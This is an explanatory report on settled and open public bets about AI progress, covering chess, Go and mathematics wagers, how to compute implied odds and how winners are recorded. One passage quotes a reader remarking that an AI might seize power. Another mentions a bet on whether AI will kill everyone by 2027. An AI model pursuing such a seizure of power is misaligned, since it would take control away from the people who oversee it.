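# The record of settled bets on AI capabilities, and what it shows about skeptics and optimists

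## What counts as a settled AI bet, and how to record who won

In a bet on AI capabilities, people who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will advance stake money or reputation on whether an AI system will do a particular thing by an agreed date. Such bets go back at least to 1968, when the Scottish chess player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Later bets have covered mathematics, image generation, self-driving cars and the growth of the US economy, and enough have ended to ask which side tends to win.

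The *optimist* in a bet wins if AI reaches the stated capability or effect by the deadline or, in a bet about business, if AI remains commercially successful. The *skeptic* takes the other side. A tally of wins is an attempt to find out which side has better judged the pace of AI, and so whose forecasts to rely on now.

People cite betting records because they include failed predictions as well as successful ones. Wired, reporting in 2002 on a new public registry of wagers called Long Bets, observed that people tend to remember only the tiny fraction of predictions that come true. The economist Bryan Caplan, a frequent bettor, concedes in Econlib's *What a Bet Shows* that a single bet is weak evidence, since someone who offers 1000:1 odds and loses may have been foolish about the odds but right about the world. Caplan compares one win to one tennis match and a long record to a tennis ranking,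 and argues that people with no time to weigh every pundit's arguments need the ranking. Tyler Cowen, who had lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, objected that betting puts winners in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of the conversation, which may be true but doesn't affect the record of who won.

A ranking does need matches under the same rules, and AI bets come in very different shapes.

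### The parts of a bet

A complete bet has parties, a claim, a deadline, stakes, odds and a way of judging the result. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which summarizes a bet five people agreed on X that August, includes nearly all of these. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's group wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

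Such written conditions are the *terms* of a bet, and much of the drafting here went into ruling out unintended ways of winning. Measuring from the previous peak excludes a rebound from a deep recession. The population figure covers only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. They will pick a neutral arbiter later to rule on any disputes. Nobody holds the money in the meantime, so payment depends on honor and reputation.

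The bet's terms stand in for a broader disagreement, the *underlying dispute*, which here is whether AI will cause explosive growth. But the winning condition involves only GDP, so the fast-growth side would win even if something other than AI raised output per person by 15%.

Bets on AI differ in how the winner is decided. For *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a wager about the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, the parties named a third person to rule if they disagreed. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), left their bet on ten hard tasks to a panel with broad discretion. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not be able to write top-level research papers on its own by 2030, and he is also the judge of the papers, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).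 In *Betting on bets* (2021), Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker described a more impersonal method from their betting column in *AI Magazine*, which was to measure what share of papers at the major AI conferences supports each side.

### From odds to implied probability

The odds fix how much each side risks, and from them one can work out the *implied probability*: the chance of winning at which a bettor would break even. Suppose a bettor risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars, and wins with probability *p*. The average gain is *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*. Setting that to zero gives

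*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Someone who risks $3 to win $1 breaks even by winning 75% of such bets, because three wins bring in $3 and one loss costs $3. The opponent, who risks $1 to win $3, breaks even at 25%. The two break-even rates always add up to 100%. The data scientist Allen Downey converts a probability into odds with the example of a football team that has a 75% chance of winning, so its odds are 75 to 25, or three to one.

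The phrase "three to one" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which side risks more. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at 3:1 in their own favor that no more than one of seven AI milestones would be met by 2030. An optimist who accepted had to risk three dollars to win one, and so needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. In 2025 Besiroglu took the optimist's side of a 3:1 bet against Litt, risking $250 to win $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He needed only a 25% chance to break even. It is therefore safer to record how much each side stands to lose.

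| Bet | Optimist risks | Skeptic risks | Optimist breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer for 2030 | $3 | $1 | 75% |
| Marcus and Brundage | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Litt and Besiroglu | $750 to win, $250 at risk | $750 | 25% |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

A bettor who cares only about the money should accept when their own probability is above the break-even point. MacAskill's probability of explosive growth should then be above 20% and Moll's below it. These limits reveal only loosely what each bettor believes. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, needed to be at least 91% sure of winning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, needed only a 9% chance that AI would fall short, and presumably thought the chance far higher. Marcus and Brundage ask readers not to infer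 Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each also pledged to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

Odds are also an imprecise guide to what a bettor believes because a bet can be a hedge. Noah Smith made this point in reply to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had called a bet "a tax on bullshit". *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* excerpts Smith's post. Someone whose savings are in AI shares might bet against AI as insurance, even at odds they consider slightly bad.

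A count of wins and losses that ignores the odds leaves out how likely each win was. In a later Econlib post, Caplan reported 21 wins and no losses. In the bet that brought the total to 21, he risked $100 to win $50, so he needed a 67% chance of winning to break even. At even chances, the probability of winning 21 independent bets in a row is about one in two million. If he had a two-in-three chance of winning each bet, the probability would be about one in 5,000, or roughly 400 times higher, though the record would still be a fine one.

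### What goes into the count

A bet enters the count if it has two named parties, dated terms, and a stake of money or recorded reputation.

The reason to require names is that a bet needs an identifiable loser. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires true names because bettors take personal responsibility for their opinions. But a lasting online handle seems good enough. Requiring legal names could exclude bets such as the $100 wager about AI images, made with a commenter in 2022 and later disputed, that Astral Codex Ten describes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

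A bet needs a date because without one the optimist can always answer "not yet" and never lose. *The AI Bookie* (Bollacker, Paritosh and Welty, 2018), published when the *AI Magazine* column opened, asked for predictions that a judge could score unambiguously when they came due, and discouraged any too general to evaluate.

A stake gives both parties a reason to read the bet's wording closely. Money clearly counts as a stake, and a donation to the winner's charity is close enough to count. Reputation is harder to measure, but Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, showed how to record it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%, against Yudkowsky's 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit because he had given the event twice the probability. One bit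 means that an observer who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If it did not happen, Christiano would earn about 0.13 of a bit, because the ratio would be 92 to 84 in his favor. With those stakes, Yudkowsky breaks even on average if the chance of an AI winning gold is about 12%, which is between the two forecasts.

One reader thought a doubling was much too strong for a question on which neither man had spent much effort, and Christiano agreed that a smaller update would be reasonable. The size of the stake is therefore debatable, but the bet still belongs in the count because both forecasts and the stake were public before the event.

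The record excludes predictions that nobody bet against, because including them would make the result depend on which lists the compiler admitted and how their authors graded them. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, reports that sixteen of seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 proved correct, "by my count". The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page, which tracks the forecasts of a yearly review of the field, has 69 graded entries, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If optimists had won 12 real bets and skeptics 8, the optimists' share would be 60%. Adding Marcus's list, with sixteen wins for the skeptics and one for the optimists, would lower that share to 13 out of 37, or 35%. Adding the *State of AI Report*'s forecasts instead, and treating every one as an optimist's claim, would make it 59% if partial hits were left out and 51% if they counted as misses.

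Someone who publishes such a list also doesn't need to find anyone who disagrees. Marcus's first prediction for 2026 is that artificial general intelligence will not arrive that year, and Marcus introduces it as one that will no longer surprise many people. Perhaps no one would have bet against it at sensible odds.

The record also excludes offers that nobody accepted. Welty and colleagues published ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz as bets awaiting challengers, but no challenger came. Counting them would add up to ten results on wording that no opponent had a chance to negotiate, and that negotiation is a large part of what makes a bet informative. Each of the three full bets in the column took several months to write, and the drafting often changed what the disagreement was about and even the positions of the people involved. Long Bets likewise treats a challenge as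 a bet only once the predictor has accepted the challenger and they have agreed on stakes. An unaccepted offer has no loser, though it may still be a clue to bias in the record.

### The side goes with the claim

The optimist in a bet is the person who bets that AI will do the thing in question, though the word is awkward when they dread that outcome. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, was the optimist about Olympiad gold. Brundage is the optimist against Marcus and thinks there should be "brakes" on AI development. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* concerns whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027, and Colbourn, who is alarmed about AI, takes the optimist's side by betting that it will.

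A bet of that sort can only be recorded as a win for the skeptic, and if the other side won, the money would be useless to them. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided the payment problem in a similar bet. According to a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him the payout if the world is still here on January 1, 2030.

Sorting by person would also distort the results. Besiroglu was the skeptic in a 2022 bet and conceded it in December 2023. Against Litt, Besiroglu was the optimist and won when Litt conceded in August 2026, before AI had met the terms. Sorting by claim gives the optimistic side both wins, whereas labeling Besiroglu either a skeptic or an optimist throughout would give that label one win and one loss.

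Business bets need care because the event in the terms may be a failure, in which case the skeptic is the one who bets that it will happen. If two people bet on whether an AI company will go bankrupt by 2030, the optimist is the one who says it will survive.

### The record sheet

An invented bet shows how the entries work. In January 2022 Ruiz, a literary translator, bets $300 against the engineer Okafor's $100 that AI will not be translating novels by the end of 2025. After arguing about the wording, they agree that Okafor wins if an established publisher sells a novel whose title page credits an AI system as the only translator, and a mutual friend agrees to judge. In October 2025 a publisher brings out a machine translation of an old adventure story, partly as a stunt. The title page meets the terms, but reviewers find the book close to unreadable. Ruiz protests, the friend rules for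 Okafor, and Ruiz pays.

| Entry | What to write | The invented bet |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Games, mathematics, language and images, or real-world use | Language and images |
| Date | When both parties accepted the terms | January 2022 |
| Deadline | Last day on which the claim can come true | December 31, 2025 |
| Odds | Each side's stake and the optimist's implied probability | Optimist $100, skeptic $300; 25% |
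| Status | Settled, conceded, near-settled or open | Settled, October 2025 |
| Winner under the terms | Optimist or skeptic | Optimist |
| Underlying dispute settled too? | Yes, partly or no, with the reason | No: the terms left out quality |

A bet is *settled* when its terms have been met or its deadline has passed, and the parties have accepted the result or a judge has ruled. It is *conceded* when one party gives up before that point. In an example from outside AI, the investor Ted Seides conceded a well-known bet to Warren Buffett in May 2017, months before it ended, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. A *near-settled* bet is still open, but its deadline is close or most people already expect a particular result, and any winner on the sheet is provisional. All other bets are *open*. Each set of terms gets one row, however many people signed up to it, so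 the growth bet has a single row even though it consists of three contracts, each between two people.

The record counts Okafor as the winner. If the compiler overruled results like this one, they would be judging the bets afresh, with hindsight and with opinions about AI. Better drafting would not eliminate the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a prediction market on which traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the outcome depended on whether a certain jacket counted as a suit. People who run such markets obsess over the fine print but still cannot cover every possible situation.

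Skeptics can win on technicalities as well. The original rules for the Olympiad challenge required the AI's code to be public before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected that the prediction could then fail even if the capability existed, and he stood by a forecast about the capability alone. Barnett and Besiroglu dropped the condition from their own terms, as did the parties to the $500 bet. If AI translation had become superb by 2025 but publishers had still credited a human editor, Ruiz would have won, and the last entry would again be "no".

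Many bets fall in between and are recorded as "partly." Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning Olympiad gold would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from perhaps 25% to 40%, but would be only weak evidence about deep facts about intelligence or whether progress is continuous. He and Yudkowsky had tried and failed to find a bet on those larger questions.

Barnett and Besiroglu had a more serious version of the same problem. They were responding to a post that gave a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. A critic pointed out that their 2030 bet made sense only for someone whose estimate was above roughly 70%, so a person could believe the post and still refuse the bet. One of the pair replied that the milestones fell well short of general intelligence and so should be much more likely than 30%, and that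 they had also offered even odds for 2026. Another reader doubted that the milestones measured the danger at all, since an AI might seize power without being able to wash dishes, which was one of the seven tests.

Ruiz and Okafor are in an easier position because they know what they disagree about. They could set a new deadline, have a panel of readers compare unlabeled translations by machines and professionals, and record the new bet in a second row.

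## Bets on chess and Go

The first settled bets on AI were about board games. These bets are also among the easiest to score, because the result of a match needs no interpretation. Three of them meet the inclusion rules. Between them, two skeptics won all three at the deadline, and both later lost to a machine.

### Levy's ten years

In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, attended an AI workshop in Edinburgh. At a party there, he beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of the field, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500 against it. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to the Computer History Museum's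 *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

The three men shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 but didn't write down the terms. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, later joined the bet with £250. He had wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and offered ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, also joined later with £250, and in about 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500. That brought the total to £1,250, apparently at even odds. The record lists the four optimists together in one row.

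Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Then the programs improved quickly. "I'd need odds the next time," Levy told Sports Illustrated (1977), when the bet had a year left to run.

The deciding match began in August 1978 in Toronto. Levy's opponent was Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, which David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had written. Levy's plan was to check for short tactical traps and otherwise make slow moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He overdid it in the first game and was lucky to draw. He won the next two, then tried a risky, tactical opening in the fourth to see what would happen, and lost. After he won the fifth, the score was 3½–1½ and there was no need for a sixth. (Some accounts give 4½–1½, which seems to credit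 Levy with the game that never took place.)

Levy judged the program at least 200 rating points weaker than himself. A player with a 200-point lead scores about 76% on average, or 3.8 points from five games, so the result was roughly as expected for such a gap. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid, but Kozdrowicki never did, so Levy received £1,000 of the £1,250.

Levy soon made a second, less well-known bet. Dan McCracken, an author of programming textbooks, suggested that Levy wouldn't dare to bet again, and in 1979 they agreed on $1,000 for another five years. In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz, the new computer champion. He recalls the score as 4–0, with perhaps one game forfeited because of a hardware fault. The table lists this bet separately.

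After that Levy would not bet again, because he could see how fast the programs were improving. He still wanted to be a target, so he offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. This report doesn't count the prize as a bet, because it had no deadline and the programmers risked nothing. Deep Thought, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University, won the full $5,000 (Chessprogramming wiki). It beat Levy 4–0 in London in December 1989, the score he had predicted. The Spectator (1989) called the result "crushing" the following week.

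The loss came a little over 11 years after the first bet's deadline and between five and six years after the second's. Both gaps probably overstate how long after the deadlines a machine became good enough to beat Levy. No serious challenger had come forward since 1984, and Levy says Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best. A program could perhaps have beaten him a year or two earlier if anyone had arranged a match.

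### Tromp, Cook and the first dan

In 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the best Go programs still played at the level of weak amateurs. Go players rise through the kyu grades, which count down to 1-kyu, and then through the dan grades, which count up from 1-dan, or *shodan*. At a computer Go tournament in Tokyo that September, the British programmer Darren Cook asked the other participants when a program would first play at shodan level. Nick Wedd, who directed the later match, reported in the British Go Journal (2011) that their answers ranged from 1999 to 2500, with a median of 2010.

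John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist then ranked 1-kyu, wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at risk. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

Thirteen years later, Tromp and Cook still had to work out what the terms of their bet meant. The original wording let Cook use any hardware he could bring to the playing site. According to computer-go.info, they narrowed this to equipment a serious enthusiast might own, worth at most $5,000. They also cut the match from ten games to seven. After two games, Tromp let Cook switch to a rented remote computer that had twice the power and cost $2.48 an hour. He also gave Cook 15 extra minutes a game, because relaying moves between the board and the computer was using up the program's time. Neither man seems to have tried to win by exploiting the bet's wording. Tromp played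 the program Many Faces of Go in London on December 28 and 29, 2010, and won the first four games, which gave him the match and the $1,000.

Tromp said afterwards that he had been lucky with the timing and would not repeat the bet. In January 2012, just over a year after the deadline, he played a rerun over the internet against a stronger program, Zen, and lost 3–1. The American Go E-Journal's preview, *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012), mentions the $1,000 only as the stake in the original bet, so the rerun helps date when a program could beat him but does not count as a winning bet for the optimists.

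The forecast that Tromp had mocked was about right. Wedd judges that a program probably reached shodan level in 2009 and certainly had by 2010, the median answer in Cook's survey. Cook still lost, for two reasons that had little to do with the pace of AI. Zen was already rated above Many Faces of Go on KGS, a popular Go server, but its author did not want it in the match. Tromp had also improved to 2-dan, two grades above his level in 1997. Wedd reports that both programs had gained about two grades in the 12 months before the match, so Tromp's own progress was worth roughly an extra year, and his margin over the deadline was not much more than that. The skeptic won under the terms of the bet, but on the underlying question of whether the experts were too optimistic, the outcome favored the optimists, if it favored either side.

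### Prizes, and the missing bet on AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in the most famous result in computer Go. No public bet between two named people on that match, or on when a program would beat a professional, appears to meet the inclusion rules.

The optimist would probably have won such a bet. Fortune (2016) reported that until AlphaGo beat a European champion in October 2015, experts had expected a win over a professional to take at least another decade. Anyone who bet on the experts' side early in 2015, with a ten-year deadline, would have lost before the end of the year.

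A skeptic did lose money on Havannah, a game in which players connect stones on a hexagonal board. In 2002 its inventor, Christian Freeling, offered €1,000 if any program could win even one game out of ten against him within a decade. In October 2012 he played three programs, which won three games between them. "I won 7-3 so I lost the challenge," Freeling wrote on MindSports. Nobody had staked anything against him, so this was another prize rather than a bet. But it shows how much the outcome depends on the terms. Freeling would have kept his money if he had only promised to win the match, and Levy would have lost his bet in the fourth game in Toronto if he had promised not to lose a single game.

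Leaving prizes out does not obviously favor skeptics or optimists, since some went unclaimed. From 1987, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered more than $1 million for a Go program that could beat trainee professionals on equal terms. Its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, and programs had won only the prizes for games in which they had a head start of 11 stones or more.

### Right about the date, wrong about the future

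| Bet | Time allowed | Result for the skeptic | Machine beats the same player | Delay after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy against McCarthy and others, £1,250 | 10 years, to August 1978 | Won 3½–1½ | December 1989 | 11 years |
| Levy against McCracken, $1,000 | 5 years, to 1984 | Won 4–0 | December 1989 | 5 to 6 years |
| Tromp against Cook, $1,000 | 13 years, to the end of 2010 | Won 4–0 | January 2012 | 1 year |

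A bet with a deadline tests whether a machine will do something by a certain date, not whether it ever can. Levy's forecasts show the difference. In 1973 he wrote that he would win his bet even if it ran for ten more years, and that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. He was right about the extra ten years, which would have ended more than a year before he played Deep Thought, but wrong about the world champion. By November 1978, weeks after collecting his winnings, he had changed his mind. He wrote in The Spectator (1978) that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible, and that a program might be world champion "within a decade or two". Deep Blue beat Kasparov 19 years later.

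At a computing conference in 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Levy's record was no evidence that a computer never would, because he would also have won the 1968 bet if machines had needed another thousand years.

A common explanation for results like these is that the early optimists misjudged the speed of AI progress but not its direction. The table fits that explanation, though the errors vary a lot in size. A machine took about twice as long to beat Levy as McCarthy had said it would. Papert, who would have bet on five years, was off by a factor of about four. Cook's deadline was about 8% too early, which is too small an error to count as much of a misjudgment at even odds.

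McCarthy, however, thought he had been wrong about how machines would get good at chess, as well as how soon. He sent his check with a friendly letter saying that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and progress had instead come from brute-force programs that examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. Some Go players were similarly disappointed. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes the hope that a strong program would have to approximate human thinking. Zen instead chose its moves mostly by playing out thousands of partly random games from each position, though readers replied that it also had a good deal of Go knowledge built in.

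That technique, Monte Carlo tree search, also made the speed of progress hard to judge. In 1997, Wedd thought Cook was the favorite. By 2006, progress had been slow for years and Tromp looked likely to win. Then programmers adopted the new method, and within four years the contest was close again. Neither bettor could have known in 1997 whether or when a breakthrough would come.

Another problem with "right direction, wrong speed" is that an optimist can say it after losing any bet. It can be checked here only because machines eventually beat Levy and Tromp. Not all the errors about speed in games were optimistic, since Freeling and the Go experts of 2015 expected machines to take longer than they did.

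The explanation also rests on very little evidence. If the three bets had been fair coin tosses, the skeptics would have had a one in eight chance of winning them all. Levy was the skeptic in two of the three, and the delay for both is measured to the same 1989 match. He and Tromp were also betting on their own play, so they could improve their chances by practicing. Levy prepared for Cray Blitz with another international master, Danny Kopec. They worked on a style of play meant to give the program nothing to attack, which Levy called the "do-nothing" strategy.

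## Bets on mathematics

Optimists have won both of the well-documented bets on mathematics, each before the deadline and at odds that made the optimist the underdog. By contrast, skeptics won all three bets on games.

### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points, and contestants have to write full proofs. In November 2021, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal at 8%. He gave AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He thought gold was likelier because it depends more on luck. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he wrote that four full solutions are enough for gold in some years, and that with four contests to try, an AI would probably get at least one fairly easy paper.

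Some readers thought 8% was too low. A former Olympiad silver medalist argued that software could already solve most geometry problems, which would be worth 14 points in a year with two of them. Another reader believed that most deep-learning researchers would give a probability above Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky's opinion to be the unusual one.

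The two men had also worded the deadline differently. Christiano's forecast was about whether an AI built before an Olympiad could win gold at it. Yudkowsky's was about the technical capability existing "by end of 2025". Early in 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold argued about the difference under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One thought Yudkowsky should win if a new OpenAI model could score gold on the 2024 paper without having seen it. Another replied that a model built after the 2024 contest couldn't count. Christiano said that only the 2025 Olympiad still counted and that the AI had to exist before it began, and he expected Yudkowsky to agree. According to a trader on Manifold, Christiano was also willing to concede the bet whether the AI worked in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.

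Within a week of the contest in July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that its experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market paid out to those who had bet on a gold medal.

The rule about public code, which Yudkowsky had objected to, would have reversed this outcome. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, OpenAI described the winner as a research model and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, had stricter terms. A "yes" required one of two organized AI challenges to show that an AI had won. Trading volume was about $1 million, and in the last trades a "yes" share cost a tenth of a cent.

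### How much the medal showed

The research group Epoch AI thought the medal was partly luck. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. His scale runs from 5 for an easy problem to 50 for a "brutal" one. A normal exam has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five problems that the AIs solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed to solve was rated 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had been as skewed toward easy problems.

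AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. A Google model had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. So five of the problems were too easy to reveal a new ability, and the sixth was too hard. Epoch still credited the models with reliability, because they had a single submission each and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in prose that no software can check automatically.

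Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published by the same author before the contest, had separated results that would generate hype from results that would tell us something new, so this was not an excuse made up afterwards. Christiano's other forecast also supports the argument. He had written that gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%, but that he would change his mind less if the hardest problems remained unsolved. The sixth problem counted as the hardest under his rule, and no AI found even the right answer, let alone a proof.

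Still, the argument is slightly overstated. Chen's ratings describe what is difficult for people. None of the publicly available models tested by the site MathArena solved the problem he rated easiest, at 5. The best of those models solved one problem and got partial credit on two others, although it could make many attempts and choose among them. Five complete proofs in one submission was a big improvement, even if we call it reliability rather than a new capability. The easy exam also did not make gold easy to win, since five full solutions were only just enough in 2025, whereas four can be enough in other years.

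The betting also suggests that the result revealed something new about AI's ability. Three days before the contest, the price on Manifold implied a 45% chance of gold. If AI had clearly been capable of gold already, the price should have been much higher. Some of the traders' doubt was presumably about how hard the problems would be, which fits Epoch's account, but it's hard to believe that all of it was.

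Later events are only a rough test of Epoch's reading, because the models kept improving. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), AI at the end of 2025 was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors, and could solve the occasional obscure research problem. That is about what Epoch's reading suggested. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Anyone who expected slow progress because of the Olympiad analysis would have been wrong within ten months.

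### Litt's early concession

Litt's bet with Besiroglu was about research. In March 2025, Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, posted a thread mocking the idea that AI would soon do everything better than people. In the discussion that followed, he guessed that models would do high-quality research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet.

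Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Besiroglu would win if the best AI models of March 2030 could produce number theory papers as good as those that *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025. The AI had to do the research autonomously, with no detailed mathematical guidance, and could use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough guess at the cost of having a top mathematician write one. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper by then, so the disagreement was mainly about autonomy.

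Litt would judge the bet himself, although he stood to lose $750 or win $250. In the comments he said he would lean toward giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear. He also said the ability had to be repeatable, so one good paper would not be enough. He made an exception for something on the scale of an AI autonomously proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

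By February 2026, less than a year into a five-year bet, he had changed his mind. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote in a statement that Marginal Revolution excerpted. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model called Astra.

Those results did not meet the terms, and Litt didn't say they did. They covered geometry, coding theory, group theory and several other fields, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* does not list number theory among them. The model found the arguments, and people then used it to help prepare the manuscripts. Cost was no obstacle, since finding all ten solutions would have taken about $2,000 of computing at an existing model's price, or $200 each. Quality was probably no obstacle either. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had said he would have recommended the May result to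 the *Annals* without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

The following week, Litt told Be Giant, "It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon." He conceded because of a forecast, though he could have kept his money for more than three more years. The record lists the bet as conceded, with Besiroglu as the winner. Because Litt ruled against himself so early, his judgment is at least unlikely to have been biased in his own favor.

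Litt gave the speed of the models' progress as one of two main reasons he had been wrong. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and a human with that knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good research. The models weren't, so Litt concluded that they lacked other abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary. Litt thinks that models still lack many of the skills human mathematicians use but can compensate because they are so superhuman in other respects.

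His second reason was that he had assumed an AI able to write one *Annals* paper would be able to write any of them. "That is definitely not true," he said in August, and described the models' good work as "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. In the comments on the terms, he had called the bet a proxy for whether the best models would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians at research. By his own account, they did not have one when he conceded. The record therefore lists the underlying dispute as only partly settled, even though the optimist won the bet.

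### The autumn results against the original terms

Two results that came after the concession make a better test of what Litt and Besiroglu wrote down, and both are in number theory.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated results. The most notable was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The full Riemann hypothesis holds that certain zeros of a function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. The proof showed that they are never more than 3/8 away from it. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics up to then "by quite a margin". Litt would very likely rank it at least as high as an ordinary *Annals* paper.

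The proof probably meets the cost condition too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, of which it said 63% were fully solved. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000 on average, still far below the $100,000 limit. That average covers all fields, however, and this particular proof could have cost much more.

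Autonomy is harder to assess. As Leech and colleagues point out, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much mathematical help the model received on most of them. Some papers were also unreliable, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Litt was the judge, so my own reading of the terms doesn't decide the bet, but a judge who had promised to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases might well have ruled for him in October.

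The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, six weeks later, is further from meeting the terms, because Litt's exception required the AI to work autonomously. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20 after working on it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, though Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

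Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the cost. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and there is no paper to compare with those in the *Annals*. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its $1 million prize for a solution until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

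### Other bets in mathematics

The $500 wager on Olympiad gold had no rule about public code, so the July 2025 results almost certainly settled it in the optimist's favor too. It adds little evidence because it depended on the same event as the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

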